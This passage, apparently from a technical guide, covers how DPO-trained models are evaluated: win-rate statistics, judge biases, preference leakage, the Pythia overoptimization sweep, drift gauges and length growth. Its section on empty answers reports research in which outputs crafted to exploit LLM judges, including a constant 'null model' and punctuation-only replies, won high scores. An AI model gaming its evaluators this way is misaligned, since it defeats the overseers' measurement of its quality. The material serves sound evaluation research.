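How researchers count ties can change the win rate a lot. With 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses, the win rate is 60% if a tie counts as half a win, 67% if researchers drop the ties, and 40% if only wins count. *AlpacaEval*, a widely used benchmark of 805 instructions, counts two identical outputs as half a win. Its second version replaces the judge's single-letter verdict with the probability the judge assigns to each answer, so if the judge gives the policy's response 70%, that response counts as 0.7 of a win.

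Judges also tend to favour a response because it comes first or second. Suppose a judge picks the first response on 20% of pairs whatever it contains, and prefers the policy's response on 60% of the others. The win rate is 68% if the policy always comes first and 48% if it always comes second. Random order gives 58% on average. Judging every pair in both orders also gives 58%, but contradictory verdicts count as ties, which lowers the standard error by about a tenth but requires twice as many judgements. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that judging in both orders worked better than random order for stronger judges that gave probabilities, with reductions of 17% to 44%.

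### How the baseline changes the meaning

In the 2023 summarization experiment, the baseline was a human-written summary of the same post. DPO won about 61% of comparisons at temperature 0 and PPO won 57%. On news articles from a different dataset, the same DPO model won only 36% of comparisons against human-written summaries, and the same PPO model won 26%. The models may have summarized news less well, or the human-written news summaries may have been harder to beat, and a win rate cannot distinguish between these explanations.

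For dialogue, the baseline was the chosen response from the preference dataset, which can be of poor quality. One chosen response to "what is 7 plus 2" was "11". The DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented method of arithmetic, and GPT-4 preferred "11" as the accurate answer.

When the baseline is the SFT model, the policy starts with a 50% win rate by construction, and any lasting departure from 50% is the effect of DPO. This is the most direct test of whether training helped, though a poor SFT model is easy to beat. Using a strong outside model as the baseline makes results from different studies easier to compare, but it can push every score toward zero. Alpaca 7B, an early open chat model, scored 26.5% against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in the first version of AlpacaEval. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists it at 2.6% against GPT-4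 Turbo, although the judge was also different.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same improvement raises the win rate less against a much stronger baseline. If a new checkpoint beats the old one 55% of the time, the win rate against a baseline as good as the old checkpoint rises from 50% to 55%. Against a baseline that the old checkpoint beats 10% of the time, the win rate rises only to 12%, and against one it beats 3% of the time, only to 3.6%. The standard error also shrinks as the win rate approaches zero, but more slowly than the gain does, so the improvement is harder to detect.

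That calculation assumes consistent preferences, but judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu and colleagues found such inconsistencies on 8.5% of instructions when GPT-4 Turbo compared three models of similar strength, and on 4.0% when the models were far apart. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21% to 23% however close the models were. Averaging over instructions removed the cycles between models, but the order of the models still depended on the baseline. Checkpoints from one DPO run are usually similar, so they resemble the case where GPT-4 Turbo was less consistent.

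Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 baselines on 750 prompts and found that models in the middle of the ranking worked best. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, was the worst baseline. It beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. For three models or fewer, they recommend comparing the models directly with each other. This advice suits most DPO experiments, which often compare one checkpoint with another.

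### How small a difference a test can detect

Without ties, the standard error of a win rate $p$ over $N$ prompts is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At a 50% win rate, the standard error is 3.1 points with 256 prompts and 1.8 points with 805. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, or 6.1 and 3.5 points respectively.

A difference between two checkpoints contains the error of both. If each checkpoint answers its own random set of prompts, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt2$ times as large. Researchers normally use the same prompts and baseline responses for both, which helps because the scores are then correlated. Where the baseline response is poor, both checkpoints tend to win. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two scores on a prompt, the standard error near 50% is

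$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat w_a-\hat w_b) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{N}}.$$

The table gives the detectable difference, in percentage points, for three correlations. This is the true difference that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

| Correlation between scores | Standard error, 256 prompts | Detectable difference, 256 prompts | Standard error, 805 prompts | Detectable difference, 805 prompts |
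|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate prompts) | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

Pairing requires no extra judging, only a saved verdict for every prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends both pairing and sampling several answers to each question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points for a paired comparison and 1 to 2 points after averaging over several answers per problem.

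Judging the two checkpoints directly against each other takes one verdict per prompt instead of two. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a one-sided test needs 617 non-tied verdicts to detect a 55% preference with 80% power, and 153 to detect 60%. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are therefore enough to detect a 55% preference, but 256 are not. Comparing each checkpoint with o3 as a baseline raises the requirement from 617 to 1,372 prompts, because the verdicts on any two models differ on only 45% of prompts.

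These figures are probably optimistic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the standard error of 1.8 points for 805 prompts should be between 2.9 and 4.4. The formula also covers only random variation in the prompts, responses and verdicts. Changing the judging instruction or retraining with another random seed could move the win rate further.

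### Agreement with human judgements

Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments of summaries with those of volunteers, mostly Stanford students. Each comparison paired a summary from one of three models with one from PPO at temperature 0. They tried two instructions for GPT-4. The simple one was to choose the summary that better covered the most important points. The concise one added a penalty for unimportant detail, because with the simple instruction GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

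| | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, humans | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple instruction | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise instruction | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement, simple instruction and humans | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, concise instruction and humans | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between two humans | 65% | not measured | 87% |

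GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other, which was the paper's justification for using it as a judge. But all six of GPT-4's win rates were lower than the corresponding human ones, and with the simple instruction GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO, while people preferred DPO. Even so, GPT-4 agreed with people on that comparison more often with the simple instruction (70%) than with the other instruction (67%).

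A judge model can agree with people on most pairs and still give the wrong win rate, because the agreement rate doesn't measure the direction of the errors. Suppose people prefer the policy's output in half of the pairs and the opponent's in the other half. A judge that reverses a random 30% of the human verdicts agrees with people on 70% of pairs and gives the correct win rate of 50%. A judge that reverses 20% of the verdicts for the policy and 40% of those for the opponent also agrees on 70% of pairs, but it gives the policy a 60% win rate.

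Random errors only make a judge less sensitive. If a judge reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of human verdicts at random, a human win rate $w$ becomes

$$\tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(w-\tfrac12\right).$$

When the judge's error rate $\varepsilon$ is 0.33, a human preference of 58% for one model appears as 52.7% in the judge's verdicts. The models keep the same ranking, but detecting the difference takes almost nine times as many prompts. Adding prompts does not remove errors that consistently favour one model.

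AlpacaEval has a larger human comparison, with four crowd workers judging each of about 650 pairs. Its GPT-4 judge matched the majority vote 69.2% of the time, against 65.7% for a single worker predicting the majority of the other three. The judge's verdicts also varied less between runs than verdicts varied between workers, and it cost $13.60 per 1,000 comparisons instead of $300. But a rule that always picks the longer response matched the majority 62.2% of the time, so a shared preference for longer responses may explain some of the agreement.

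The workers are an imperfect standard too. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), the project that collected the annotations, selected 16 workers from a pool of 34 because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test items. AlpacaEval's documentation warns that even these workers often put style above factual accuracy.

Judges look much better when they are tested on ranking whole models. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models, and 0.98 after correcting for response length. Averaging over 805 instructions removes most of the random error, and the 38 models compared differ widely in ability. Ranking two checkpoints that differ by a few points is much harder, and a high leaderboard correlation is weak evidence that a judge can do it.

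### Human votes on DPO-trained models

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which presents the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) studied models that differed only in which reward model had labelled their training pairs. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts and scored the responses with nine reward models. For each reward model, they built a dataset that used its top-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen one and a response at a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one. They then tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each dataset using DPO with a beta of 0.1.

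The team then put the nine DPO models on Chatbot Arena beside three unmodified Llama models and collected 12,190 human votes in six days. The best DPO model scored 1216, the worst 1172 and the starting model 1178. On the Arena's scale, a 44-point gap means users would prefer the best model to the worst 56% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error.

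Accuracy on individual human-labelled pairs was the best predictor of these votes, with a correlation of 0.77, or 0.80 when the calculation gave more weight to a reward model's weakest categories. How well a reward model ranked 20 well-known chat models had almost no correlation with the votes. With only nine models, though, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team compared many metrics before finding the best one.

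Accuracy may also stop mattering above a certain level. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, although it trained them with PPO rather than DPO.

The study gives a reason to choose a judge by its accuracy on pairs rather than its leaderboard correlation. However, none of the nine labellers was a judge model, and the study did not compare judge win rates for the finished models with the votes. On 16,038 human-labelled pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the voter 67.7% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%, and the best reward model 66.6%. Combining several judges raised agreement only to 68.6%.

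Frick and colleagues also tested judges on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, using answer keys and software tests to determine correctness. Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer 68% of the time with the judging instruction from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 59% with AlpacaEval's. On programming tasks it was close to chance with either instruction. Bavaresco (2025) found similar variation in JUDGE-BENCH, which compares 11 models with human annotations in 20 datasets. A judge that agrees with people about summaries may therefore be unreliable on code.

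### Self-preference and empty answers

Judges tend to favour their own responses. This bias is hard to measure because a strong judge's responses may be better than the alternatives. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts independent gold judgements from the judge's scores and treats the difference as bias. Reasoning models show the bias too, and rewriting all responses in one style reduces it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that labels naming a response's author can bias judges in either direction, so the judging instruction should leave out model names.

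In DPO experiments, self-preference matters most when the judge also wrote the baseline responses. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo for both. If GPT-4 Turbo favored its own answers by a constant amount, every policy's score would be lower, but comparisons between policies would stay mostly intact. The bias would distort these comparisons more if training made one policy sound more like GPT-4 Turbo. AlpacaEval's maintainers consider the problem small, because Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked a subset of the leaderboard in the same order as GPT-4 Turbo did.

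Judge models can give high scores to text that does not answer the instruction. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that returns the same irrelevant text to every instruction. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the best verified real model had 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, another judge-based benchmark. The team designed the text to exploit the judge. Simpler constant answers that only asked for a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons.

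An ordinary DPO run is unlikely to produce such a text, since it never queries the judge. The risk grows if developers repeatedly use the judge's scores to choose data, settings or new training pairs. Reading a sample of the winning responses would expose a null model immediately.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o was asked to check answers and marked responses containing only punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time. The paper also presents specially trained judges that are fooled much less often. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation varies substantially with the instructions it is given for judging.

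*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes two training-free remedies for position bias and similar errors, and tests them on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4. One adds a warning about the bias to the judging instruction. The other has the judge check its first verdict for bias and then decide again.

### When the judge also labelled the training pairs

If GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and then judges the policy, a rising win rate shows that the policy has learned GPT-4's preferences and applies them to new prompts. The win rate would rise in the same way if some of those preferences were mistaken. For example, if GPT-4 overrates confident answers, DPO trains the policy to sound more confident, and GPT-4 then rates its answers higher.

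*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) measured this effect with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both data sources and judges. In the main experiment, each model wrote responses to 30,000 prompts, and student models learned to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning. The leakage score compares a judge's win rate for its own student with the average of its own and another judge's win rates for that student. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%, because 60 is 20% higher than 50.

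For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. In a separate test of DPO, the team first trained Mistral-7B on human-written answers and sampled two responses per prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini each labelled the pairs, and the team ran DPO once on each set of labels. The score fell to 5.2%, equivalent to a win rate of about 52.6% from a model's own labeller and 47.4% from the other judge.

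The DPO figures, 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval, are only suggestive. A control that put examples in the prompt without any training scored −2.7%, so chance could account for a few points. But a bias of this size would matter in comparisons where the expected difference is about 5 points, and adding test prompts would not reduce it. Many DPO datasets also contain responses written by a model related to the judge. The fine-tuning result is a concern for these datasets too, because the policy can pick up that model's style along with the judge's preferences.

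A different judge from the same company is not fully independent. The fine-tuning score was 8.9% when Li and colleagues replaced the two judges with closely related models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.8% when they used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' writing, so asking a judge whether a response looks familiar is not a safeguard. A small trained classifier could tell three students apart 82% of the time, which suggests the students had inherited a recognizable style.

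Paraphrasing to remove stylistic features cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. A test with human labels measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related student than an unrelated model. Changing the prompt did not reduce this bias, but calibrating the verdicts on held-out data lowered it from 17.8 to 7.3. If the SFT model is the baseline, some of the leakage should also cancel, because the policy and the baseline share whatever style the SFT model had already learned.

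### Gold measure or second proxy

The same model can legitimately label and grade if its preferences define the goal. Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model for both roles, and the sentiment classifier filled both in the film-review experiments. Such a judge can show whether DPO learns the labeller's preferences and whether its performance by that standard later declines. The judge is a gold measure within the experiment, but the result is weak evidence of what people would prefer.

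Using a judge to support claims about human preference requires human labels on responses like the ones it will grade. The average difference between the judge's score and the human score on the same pairs estimates the judge's offset. If the two disagree on a third of pairs, estimating the offset with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes about 830 labelled pairs, while measuring the human win rate directly with the same precision takes only 625. A judge therefore reduces human labelling only if the same offset applies to many comparisons. DPO can change the offset by moving the policy toward features that the judge overrates, such as length.

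A second judge helps reveal errors specific to one model. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) re-scored 3,200 responses from 16 experimental conditions with five judge configurations. The five configurations ranked the conditions almost identically, with correlations from 0.968 to 1, but the main judge scored 9.9 points more leniently than the median judge. Absolute scores from different judges are therefore not interchangeable, and matching rankings could still reflect a bias that all the judges share.

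The 2023 summarization experiment meets some of these conditions. People labelled the training pairs, so GPT-4 was judging models trained on human preferences rather than its own. With the concise instruction, GPT-4's win rates for the three models were 4, 11 and 5 points below the human ones. GPT-4 is still useful for detecting large differences, but these offsets vary too much to settle whether DPO's 61% is really better than PPO's 57%. The direct human comparison is stronger evidence. DPO won 58% of the time, more than two standard errors above an even split.

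## The Pythia summarization sweep: KL divergence against judge win rate

In 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured drift and win rate at the same checkpoints in 63 training runs on Reddit summaries, to see whether DPO and similar methods suffer from overoptimization. They also checked whether the loss or the implicit-reward accuracy predicted the win rate, and plotted win rates against a drift estimate computed without sampling from the policy.

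### The protocol

The sweep used about 92,000 preference pairs from TL;DR, a public dataset in which people compared two summaries of the same Reddit post. The models were from Pythia, a family of open language models, and had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model first went through SFT on TL;DR, and the result served as both the starting point and the reference model. The team then trained each size with each combination of three losses and seven values of beta, for a total of 63 runs. Each run lasted one epoch, a single pass through the pairs, which takes about 720 updates at 128 pairs per update.

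All three losses belong to direct alignment algorithms, methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each is a function of the reward margin $z$ alone:

| Method | Loss for a pair with margin $z$ | Effect once the margin passes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(z)$ | keeps widening the margin, ever more weakly |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | $(z-1)^2$ | pulls the margin back to 1 |
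| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | stops |

At a margin of 1, the slope of the DPO loss is still 54% of its initial value, and at a margin of 3 it is 9%. For IPO and SLiC, beta sets the target log-ratio difference, which is 100 when beta is 0.01.

Every measurement used the same 256 held-out posts. The policy summarized them at temperature 1, with a limit of 512 tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the one in the dataset, in random order. The team measured each finished model and four intermediate checkpoints, so the full graph has about 315 points. They used the same temperature for the KL and the win rate, so both describe the same kind of answers.

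On a graph of win rate against KL, each point's height is much less certain than its horizontal position. With 256 samples, a KL of 50 nats has a standard error of about 0.6 nats if the log-ratios are roughly normal, while a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points.

### The win rate rises and then falls

With all three losses, the win rate rose with KL at first, then fell as KL kept growing. As expected, smaller values of beta led to larger KL at the end of training. The loosely constrained, small-beta runs usually reached their highest win rate after training on a quarter of the data. After that, their win rates fell while their KL kept rising almost without interruption.

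A quarter of the data is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 150. The best checkpoint in such a run therefore came soon after the learning rate reached its full value. Preference training used each pair only once, so the later decline can't be overfitting from memorizing examples over repeated passes.

The 1-billion-parameter model did worst. At the same beta, it moved much further from its reference model than the larger models did, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's win rate fell less, and with IPO it fell little or not at all. The largest IPO runs are therefore an exception to the paper's general statement that all the losses show clear overoptimization.

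This effect of size differs from what Gao and colleagues found with reinforcement learning. Their policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. But they kept the reward model fixed while they varied the policy's size. In DPO the policy also supplies the implicit reward, so a larger policy comes with a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models gave better gold scores, which fits the pattern in the Pythia runs.

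IPO's lower KL at the same beta is plausible given its loss, which pulls large margins back. It is harder to say whether IPO makes better use of a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare optimization methods, because a change unrelated to quality can add a lot of KL, while a well-aimed change that adds little KL can alter behaviour substantially. In their data, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The humps for DPO, IPO and SLiC are each informative, but the KL at which one method's win rate peaks is not a target for another method.

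A run can reach a given KL with a small beta in a few updates or with a larger beta in many, and the route could affect output quality. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning acted like early stopping, changing how far the policy moved but not its gold score at a given KL. If the same holds for DPO, stopping a small-beta run early would work as well as choosing a larger beta. The Pythia graphs plot checkpoints from both kinds of run on one curve, which relies on this equivalence more than it tests it.

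Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the points with a curve from Gao and colleagues' reward-model research, using the win rate in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about as well, so more than one formula fits the data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since disproved the idea that the best possible reward gain grows with the square root of KL.

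The peak will probably fall at a different KL on other datasets. Aouad and colleagues point out that, for a reward model learned from comparisons, the KL at which the gold score starts to fall must depend on the number of comparisons. A DPO run with 10,000 pairs, or with noisier labels, could well peak at a different KL.

### Accuracy and loss against the win rate

If the training metrics tracked the win rate, there would be no need to sample 256 summaries from every checkpoint and pay for judging. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues therefore plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its implicit-reward accuracy and against its loss. For DPO and SLiC, they found little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, which disappeared within each model size. Larger models classify the pairs better and write better summaries, so pooling the sizes produces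 a correlation even if accuracy is useless for choosing between two checkpoints of the same model. The plots of loss against win rate looked similar.

The loss comparison is a weaker test than the accuracy comparison because losses, unlike accuracies, are not on a common scale across runs with different betas. A scatter plot that mixes seven beta settings would look disordered even if the loss were a good guide within a single run.

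It has two others. One is that a correlation measures how well a straight line fits. Suppose accuracy climbs steadily from 60% to 68% over five checkpoints, while the win rate is 40%, 48%, 50%, 48% and 40%. The correlation is zero, although accuracy and win rate are closely related. A developer who knew this curve could use accuracy to decide when to stop, but picking the checkpoint with the highest accuracy would give one of the two with the lowest win rate.

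Noise is the other problem. An accuracy of 65% on 256 pairs has a standard error of 3 points, about the same as the win rate's. Suppose the checkpoints' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points and their true win rates have a standard deviation of 8. Independent errors of this size would then make a true correlation of 0.6 look like 0.4. This much noise could hide a moderate relationship within a single model size, but it wouldn't hide a strong one.

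The sweep is good evidence against picking the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, and weaker evidence that accuracy contains no information. A policy can rank stored pairs well and still write badly because, when beta is small, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the exact solution of the RLHF objective magnifies any error in the reward. Suppose a bad response has a reference probability of 1%, and the implicit reward overrates it by 1 relative to everything else. The policy gives it a probability of 6.9% when beta is 0.5 and 99.6% when beta is 0.1. If the response is in none of the stored pairs, the accuracy is the same in both cases. The paper makes a similar argument at the token level, where a smaller beta makes the policy rely more on its most optimistic estimates for continuations that the data never covered.

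### A drift gauge from the chosen responses

The log does contain one rough measure of drift. Developers had noticed that DPO often makes the chosen responses less probable, which looks like a malfunction in a method that is supposed to favour them. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argued that the fall is what one should expect. Their argument starts from samples of the reference model, whose average log-ratio is exactly minus the forward KL. It is zero before the first update and negative as soon as the two models differ. If developers made the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, those responses can stand in for its samples:

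$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim D}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}\right] \approx -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

SFT has already made the chosen responses about as probable as it can, so any further change makes them less probable. The rejected responses can fall further in probability at the same time, so the margin still grows. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues saw this when they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on TL;DR after SFT.

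Hugging Face's trainer logs the average chosen reward, which is beta times the left-hand side. Dividing it by beta and changing the sign gives the gauge. A chosen reward of −2 means a forward KL of about 20 nats if beta is 0.1 and about 40 nats if beta is 0.05, so raw rewards can't be compared across runs with different betas. The evaluation log is a better source than the training log, because the policy may have learned particular chosen responses in the training pairs, which would make the drift look too small.

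Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues computed the gauge on held-out pairs for the whole sweep and plotted the win rate against its square root. The plot closely resembled the one for KL, with win rates rising and then dipping past a threshold. Before that threshold, models with more training gave the chosen summaries less probability but wrote better summaries. A falling chosen reward is therefore neither a reason to abort a run nor a sign of progress, since it keeps falling after the win rate peaks. Finding the peak requires grading samples from at least a few checkpoints, after which the gauge may help to place similar runs on the curve.

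### When the gauge fails

The approximation has a known error term. Write $D_w$ for the distribution of the chosen responses. By the identity for stored responses in the film-review section, the gauge equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(D_w\,\|\,\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(D_w\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is small only if the reference model fits the chosen responses well. Suppose it is 10 nats, and training lowers the first term from 10 to 8. The policy has clearly changed, but the gauge gives −2, which is impossible for a KL divergence.

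Something like this happened when Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues skipped SFT before DPO. The implicit rewards showed little overall trend, and those of the chosen responses stayed above zero throughout training. A developer using the gauge would have seen a negative number despite real drift. The sample log from Thinking Machines has an average chosen reward of 0.054, so it also gives a negative value, whatever beta was. A positive chosen reward is easy to spot. The error is harder to notice when the reference model fits the chosen responses only moderately well, because the gauge then gives a believable number that is too low.

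If Song and colleagues are right that the reference model resembles the source of all the responses, the gauge should average over both the chosen and rejected ones. With average log-ratios of −20 on the chosen responses and −60 on the rejected ones, the original gauge gives 20 nats and the pooled one gives 40. Computing both takes no extra work, and a large gap between them shows that the estimate depends heavily on an assumption about the data.

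### Where the lost probability goes

Even a perfect estimate of the forward KL would not show which responses gained the probability that the chosen ones lost. Song and colleagues illustrate the good and bad cases with two synthetic experiments. In the first, 16 numerical features determined the reward of each of 100 possible responses. DPO trained on 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them, excluding the best response. The chosen responses lost probability and the best response gained it, because the policy had learned from the comparisons which features were valuable. In the second experiment, the 500 responses had no features in common, so comparisons among half of them carried no information about the rest. DPO still moved probability to the uncovered half, where the rewards could be anything. Language models are closer to the first case, since similar texts have similar internal representations,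 but the features that texts share may not be the ones people care about.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained language models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell only from 0.98 to 0.39, but "No" and "Never" were among the words that gained. The log-ratio was −3.5 for the harmless change and −0.9 for the harmful one, so using it to measure harm would have ranked them in the wrong order.

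The same happened on a larger scale when the team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Probability moved from the chosen refusals to answers that complied, and the refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had very similar internal representations prevented this.

Razin and colleagues also saw chosen responses lose probability in base models that had not gone through SFT. The SFT argument therefore explains why the chosen reward should fall in the standard pipeline, but SFT is not the only cause. Their analysis suggests that similarity between the chosen and rejected responses also matters, because lowering the probability of the rejected response can lower that of a similar chosen one. In the Pythia runs without SFT, on whole summaries, the chosen rewards stayed positive, so how much each cause contributes probably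 depends on the data.

### How much weight the sweep can bear

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained each configuration once and gave no error bars, because they used their computing budget to cover more configurations. This matters most for claims about a single run. If five checkpoints all had the same true win rate and independent errors of 3.1 points, the best would beat the last by an average of 3.6 points through luck alone. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, because all the checkpoints summarize the same posts, the gap would still be about 2.6 points. A peak of that height in one run is therefore weak evidence of overoptimization. The evidence for the hump is that it recurs across losses, model sizes and beta values. Its exact timing, a quarter of the way through training, is less certain, because with so few checkpoints the true peak could easily be earlier or later.

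Training itself adds some randomness. Song and colleagues ran DPO on the same dataset with three random seeds for each of two Pythia models. The win rate had a standard deviation of 2.5 points for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the 2.8-billion one. The KL averaged 44.9 nats for the smaller model and 69.0 for the larger, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.1. Three seeds are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, but a new seed appears to change the KL by a few percent and the win rate by up to a few points. The larger model also drifted further in their runs, whereas larger models drifted less in the sweep. They trained with low-rank adapters, which update only a small set of added parameters, so the relation between size and drift may depend on the training method.

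GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge. In the 2023 experiment, the gap between GPT-4's verdicts and human verdicts varied from model to model. If that gap also changes as a policy drifts, the win rate curve could peak earlier or later with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge than with human judges. A drop of a few points in win rate might not show up in human verdicts.

The sweep also covers only one task and one family of fairly small models. As a check, the team plotted KL against GPT-4 win rates for Google's Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, using only DPO and SLiC, and found similar trends. This makes it less likely that the hump is peculiar to Pythia or to summaries. However, Gemma 2 2B is smaller than two of the three Pythia models, so the check does not test larger models. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) later measured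 DPO on the same dialogue data at four values of beta, and describes humped curves as common for direct alignment algorithms.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence on larger models in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC. They used a reward model to compare the outputs with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 433 prompts, then plotted the win probability against the average log-probability of the chosen responses, which is the chosen part of the gauge without the reference model. A quadratic fitted these points with 24% less error than a straight line for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model. For DPO and IPO, very large gaps between chosen and rejected log-probabilities coincided with falling win probability after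 1,000 updates, about halfway through the epoch. This decline came later than in the loosest Pythia runs, but the data, starting models and learning rates were all different.

Shi and colleagues also propose two warning signs that require no judge. Both use the model's ten most likely tokens at each position. The first is a fall in the entropy over these tokens, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability among them. The entropy tends to rise at first as the chosen responses lose probability, and a later fall means that other tokens are overtaking those of the chosen responses. The second is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which means that the model's output is becoming more random. In their experiments, both signs accompanied declining win probability. They are more specific than the forward-KL gauge because they reflect how the next-token probabilities have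 changed, not only how much probability the chosen responses have lost.

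## Longer answers and length-controlled scoring

DPO models tend to write longer answers than their reference models, and judge models tend to rate longer answers higher. A higher judge win rate after DPO can therefore come from better content, more words, or both. Researchers have tried to separate the two by penalizing length during training and adjusting the win rate afterwards.

### Length growth under DPO

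*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) measured the growth in response length on TL;DR, the Reddit summarization dataset, and on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. In both datasets, the chosen responses are slightly longer than the rejected ones. The table gives lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Mean, chosen | Mean, rejected | Median, chosen | Median, rejected | Standard deviation, chosen |
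|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | 79.6 | 75.7 | 57 | 51 | 74.0 |
| TL;DR summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 36 | 34 | 13.9 |

The difference in mean length is 5% for dialogue and 8% for summaries. The team trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia with DPO at betas of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and sampled 256 answers from each model. These answers were about twice as long on average as those in the datasets, and smaller betas produced longer answers. DPO had greatly amplified the length preference in the pairs.

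Some setups produce much smaller increases than a doubling. When Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on the AI-ranked dataset UltraFeedback, its average answer grew by 9%, from 252 to 276 tokens. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on UltraFeedback with six Llama and Qwen models, whose answers to AlpacaEval's instructions grew by between 8% and 41%. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, five of the six models wrote longer answers, but Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers shrank from 359 to 321 tokens.

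### Why the answers grow

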